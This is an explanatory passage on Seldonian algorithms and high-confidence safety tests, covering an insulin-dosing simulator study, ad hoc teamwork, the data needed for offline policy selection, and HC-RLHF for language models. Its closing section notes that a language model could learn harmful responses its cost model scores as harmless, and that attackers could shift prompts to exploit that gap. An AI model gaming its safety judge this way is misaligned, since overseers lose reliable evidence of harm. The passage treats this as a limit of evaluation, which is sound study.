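Each outcome is one day with one decision, the choice of the pair, so it has only one importance ratio. A pair inside the new box is four times as likely as before, and a pair outside it is impossible. The version of importance sampling that Thomas and colleagues used drops the days outside the box and rescales the rest, which leaves a plain average over about a quarter of the days. After 180 days, each box has about 45 days of data.

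The algorithm tests all 27 boxes on every record instead of splitting the data. The current treatment also needs a bound, so each of the 28 bounds gets an error allowance of δ/28. If the penalty varied equally under both treatments, a box would have to look better than the current treatment by about two thirds of a standard deviation to pass after 180 days.

Thomas and colleagues reduced the noise by using a model of a different virtual patient to predict part of each day's result. The model's best settings would have caused frequent hypoglycemia in the patient under treatment, but the model still helped because the algorithm used it only to remove predictable variation, not to choose doses.

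In 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes returned a new box after one month of data, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and almost always after about 180. It never returned a box that increased the penalty for low blood sugar, so the true failure rate at any one data size is at most 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Without the extra model, the algorithm made some harmful changes, but in well under 5 percent of trials.

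A standard method that picked the best-looking box without a safety test always changed the treatment and often made hypoglycemia worse, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data before at least 95 percent of its changes were harmless. The safety test therefore delayed frequent changes by roughly one to two and a half months.

All of these experiments used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They included only one virtual adult, so the results do not show how quickly the method would work for other patients.

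The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a later tutorial on the same task, reports much slower progress. It used a different simulator and a different virtual adult, with 100 trials at each of ten data sizes up to 2,500 days. The learner first returned solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. It never violated the constraint, while a version without the constraint or the test still violated it with up to 100 days of data.

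Part of the difference probably comes from the search. The toolkit's learner could place its box anywhere within the original ranges, so it had to split the data, keeping half for the safety test. Its box covered a third of the original area, so 1,000 days left only about 170 usable days for the test. The patients may also have had different margins, and the comparison does not show how much each cause contributed.

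The earliest solutions may be unreliable. At 15 days, the safety test had only two or three usable days on average, far too few for the normal approximation behind the t-test. The tutorial also compared each box with a fixed limit that its developers had estimated from 5,000 simulated days, which no clinic would have for a new patient.

The developers had first let the search choose the size of the box, but it overfit by shrinking the box until only a few days were left inside. Penalizing small boxes did not fully solve the problem, so they fixed the area.

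### Cooperating with unknown teammates

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to work with partners it does not control, such as a warehouse robot among robots from other companies. The user supplies candidate policies, four in each experiment, and the algorithm tests each one with an error allowance of δ/4. It returns the passing policy with the highest estimated reward.

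The algorithm uses a doubly robust estimate to reduce the variance caused by the weights. It first sets aside part of the data to model how the environment responds and which type of partner is present. The model predicts the value of each action, and the weights apply only to the difference between the prediction and what happened. An accurate model reduces the variance by making this difference small. If the model is poor, the variance remains, but the estimate is still right on average because the old policy's probabilities are known.

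| Task | Decisions per episode | δ | Episodes of data | How often the t-test version returned a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World, a coordination game | 200 | 0.15 | 20 to 2,000 | About 25% with 20 episodes |
| Two-player blackjack | At most 10 | 0.05 | 10 to 10,000 | Began to return policies at about 5,000 |
| Foraging, where agents collect food together | 25 | 0.05 | 10 to 10,000 | About 75% with 10,000 |

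Chain World has by far the longest episodes but needed the least data. It has only ten positions, so a model can learn it quickly, whereas the foraging task has more than 31,000 combinations of situation and action. Chain World's δ was also looser. Episode length matters less when a model can predict most of what happens. With per-decision importance sampling, which used no model, the algorithm rarely returned a solution in Chain World and never did in blackjack.

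In blackjack, the t-test version occasionally returned a bad policy when the data set was very small. The version with an exact bound, an empirical Bernstein inequality, returned no bad policies, but it returned policies less often. In Chain World, a baseline that skipped the test and chose the policy with the highest estimated reward returned an unacceptable policy 10 to 25 percent of the time.

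Neither version of the algorithm returned a bad policy in the foraging task, but with only 30 runs at each size, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, nearly twice δ. In blackjack and foraging, Zorzi and colleagues also limited the estimates to a plausible range. This reduces variance but can introduce bias, and the exact bound assumes unbiased estimates.

The solution rates depend on the limits that Zorzi and colleagues chose. They set each limit so that only some candidates met it, and in blackjack only one did. A different limit would have changed the margins and therefore the amount of data needed. The method also assumes that the partners behave the same way after the agent's policy changes, but a human partner might behave differently.

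### How much data it takes to choose among policies

A learner that isn't given a list of four good candidates has to search for one, and importance sampling can mislead the search. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill give an example in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* with ten positions in a row. Moving left returns the agent to the start and earns 1 point, while moving right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last position, where each further move right earns 10. The logged policy moved left or right with equal probability at each of 200 steps.

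One candidate policy goes left 99 percent of the time and the other goes right 99 percent of the time. The second is much better, and both differ equally from the coin toss that generated the logs. With 1,000 logged runs, importance sampling ranked the worse candidate higher about 60 percent of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95 percent of the time. The logs rarely contain the long streaks of moves to the right that earn the large reward.

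In a Seldonian search, such an error leads to NSF or a mediocre policy. Doroudi and colleagues also built selection rules that return "No Fair Comparison" when there are too few data. Those rules rely on the largest possible weight, which grows exponentially with the length of the run. Another of their examples has two actions, 50 decisions and a single rewarding sequence, and its data requirement exceeds 10¹⁴ samples.

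*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, choosing the best of several policies is no easier than measuring how good each one is. The proof adds a decision at the start of a task between taking a known payment and following the policy. A method that reliably picks the better option reveals whether the policy is worth more than the payment. Repeating the choice with different payments narrows down the policy's value, so any method that needs little data to choose between policies could also measure their values with little data.

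In the worst case, with A actions, H decisions and a tolerated loss of ε, any reliable method needs at least on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes. With two actions, A^(H−1) is 512 for ten decisions and about 524,000 for twenty.

Real problems can be much easier than this. Liu and colleagues describe two sets of conditions under which a modest amount of data is enough. Both require coverage, meaning the logs contain every situation and action that the candidate policies would often encounter.

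Fitted Q evaluation can estimate each policy's value by learning to predict future reward from the current situation. It needs logged data with good coverage and a type of model that can represent those predictions. No logged run has to match the new policy from start to finish, because the method can join the beginning of one run to the end of another that passed through the same situation.

The other approach compares value functions, which predict the total future reward of each action. A correct value function's prediction at each step equals the next reward plus its prediction for the following step, and the Bellman error measures how far a function departs from this. Choosing the candidate with the smallest error works if the candidates include a nearly correct value function and the logs cover the best possible policy. If no candidate is nearly correct, the method can fail even with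 unlimited data. For example, multiplying a perfect value function by 100 doesn't change which actions it selects, but gives it a very large Bellman error.

In simple control tasks with good coverage, both approaches chose good policies given about 1,000 episodes, though neither was best in every task. On data from two Atari games, neither consistently beat a random choice. For 90 policies in each game, the rank correlation between estimated and true performance was 0.12 in Seaquest and 0.02 in Breakout, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

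These methods could improve the search in a Seldonian algorithm, but they don't replace its safety test. They return a best guess without a confidence bound, and the user often cannot verify from the logs that the conditions hold.

### Language models can produce their own test data

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response can involve hundreds of decisions. Reweighting old responses would not work, because even if each token's ratio had an average square of only 1.04, as in the 60 percent column above, the average squared weight of a 300-token response would be about 129,000.

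But a developer can have a new model answer held-out prompts before any user sees its responses, so no reweighting is needed. HC-RLHF, the 2025 language-model method, does this. Each prompt gives one measurement, however long the response is.

The measurements come from a learned judge. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and label separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness labels train a reward model and the harmfulness labels train a cost model, C, whose score should be higher for more harmful responses. The constraint function is

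g(θ) = E[ C(prompt, response) ] − τ

where the average covers prompts and the responses that model θ gives to them, and τ is the user's limit. The algorithm trains the language model on the candidate prompts and runs a t-test on the cost scores of its responses to the safety prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports experiments on three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with repeated trials only for the smallest. With τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training records drawn by resampling, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none violated the constraint on a large held-out set.

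The buffer probably explains much of this. With a batch of 100 prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, the search target would be an average cost about 0.56 standard deviations below the limit. The safety test adds a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate anywhere near the target would pass almost every time. The test never rejected a candidate, so the experiment gives no evidence of how well the test catches bad ones.

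### Why a few expensive runs are not enough

If 30 runs in a row all return a solution, the no-solution rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 such runs in a row. Estimating a rate near 10 percent to within 5 points would take about 140 runs. Each run trains a language model, which took four high-end graphics processors (GPUs) in the experiments.

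The larger Llama model had one run at each of five limits, from τ = 0 down to −12, with 72,000 training records and 4,000 kept for the test. HC-RLHF's model met every limit on held-out data, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a cost constraint but no test, missed the two strictest. But a method that broke the limit in 30 percent of runs would still meet all five limits about 17 percent of the time. The runs also can't show how the solution rate changes with the amount of data, because each limit had only one data size and one attempt.

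Researchers could learn more from each run by reporting the average and standard deviation of the safety scores along with whether the candidate passed. They could then use the t-test formula to estimate how likely that candidate would be to pass with fewer safety prompts. The estimate would not include variation between training runs, which only more runs can measure.

### What the cost model leaves out

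The safety test supports conclusions only about the cost model's scores, which can differ from real harm. The test uses new prompts but the same cost model as training. If the language model learns to write harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, those responses will pass the test at any sample size.

The limit τ is hard to interpret. The training objective for the cost model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change how well the model fits the preference data. Zero therefore has no fixed meaning as a boundary between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. A user would have to calibrate τ, for example by having people rate responses with different scores.

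Some evidence comes from a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which compared the harmlessness of the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

The constraint also applies to an average, so a model can satisfy it even if some responses far exceed the limit. If 99 percent of responses score −5 and 1 percent score +50, the average is −4.45, which meets a limit of zero. StepCOPS addresses this weakness more directly by setting a lower bound on a policy's worst results.

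The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts that the safety data contain. Suppose a model scores −2 on ordinary prompts and +10 on requests for dangerous help. If such requests make up 1 percent of prompts, the average is −1.88 and the model meets a limit of zero. If attackers exploit the weakness and the share rises to 20 percent, the average becomes 0.4 and the model violates the constraint. A larger safety set drawn from the old prompts would not reveal the violation, so the developer would need to test the model again on recent ones.
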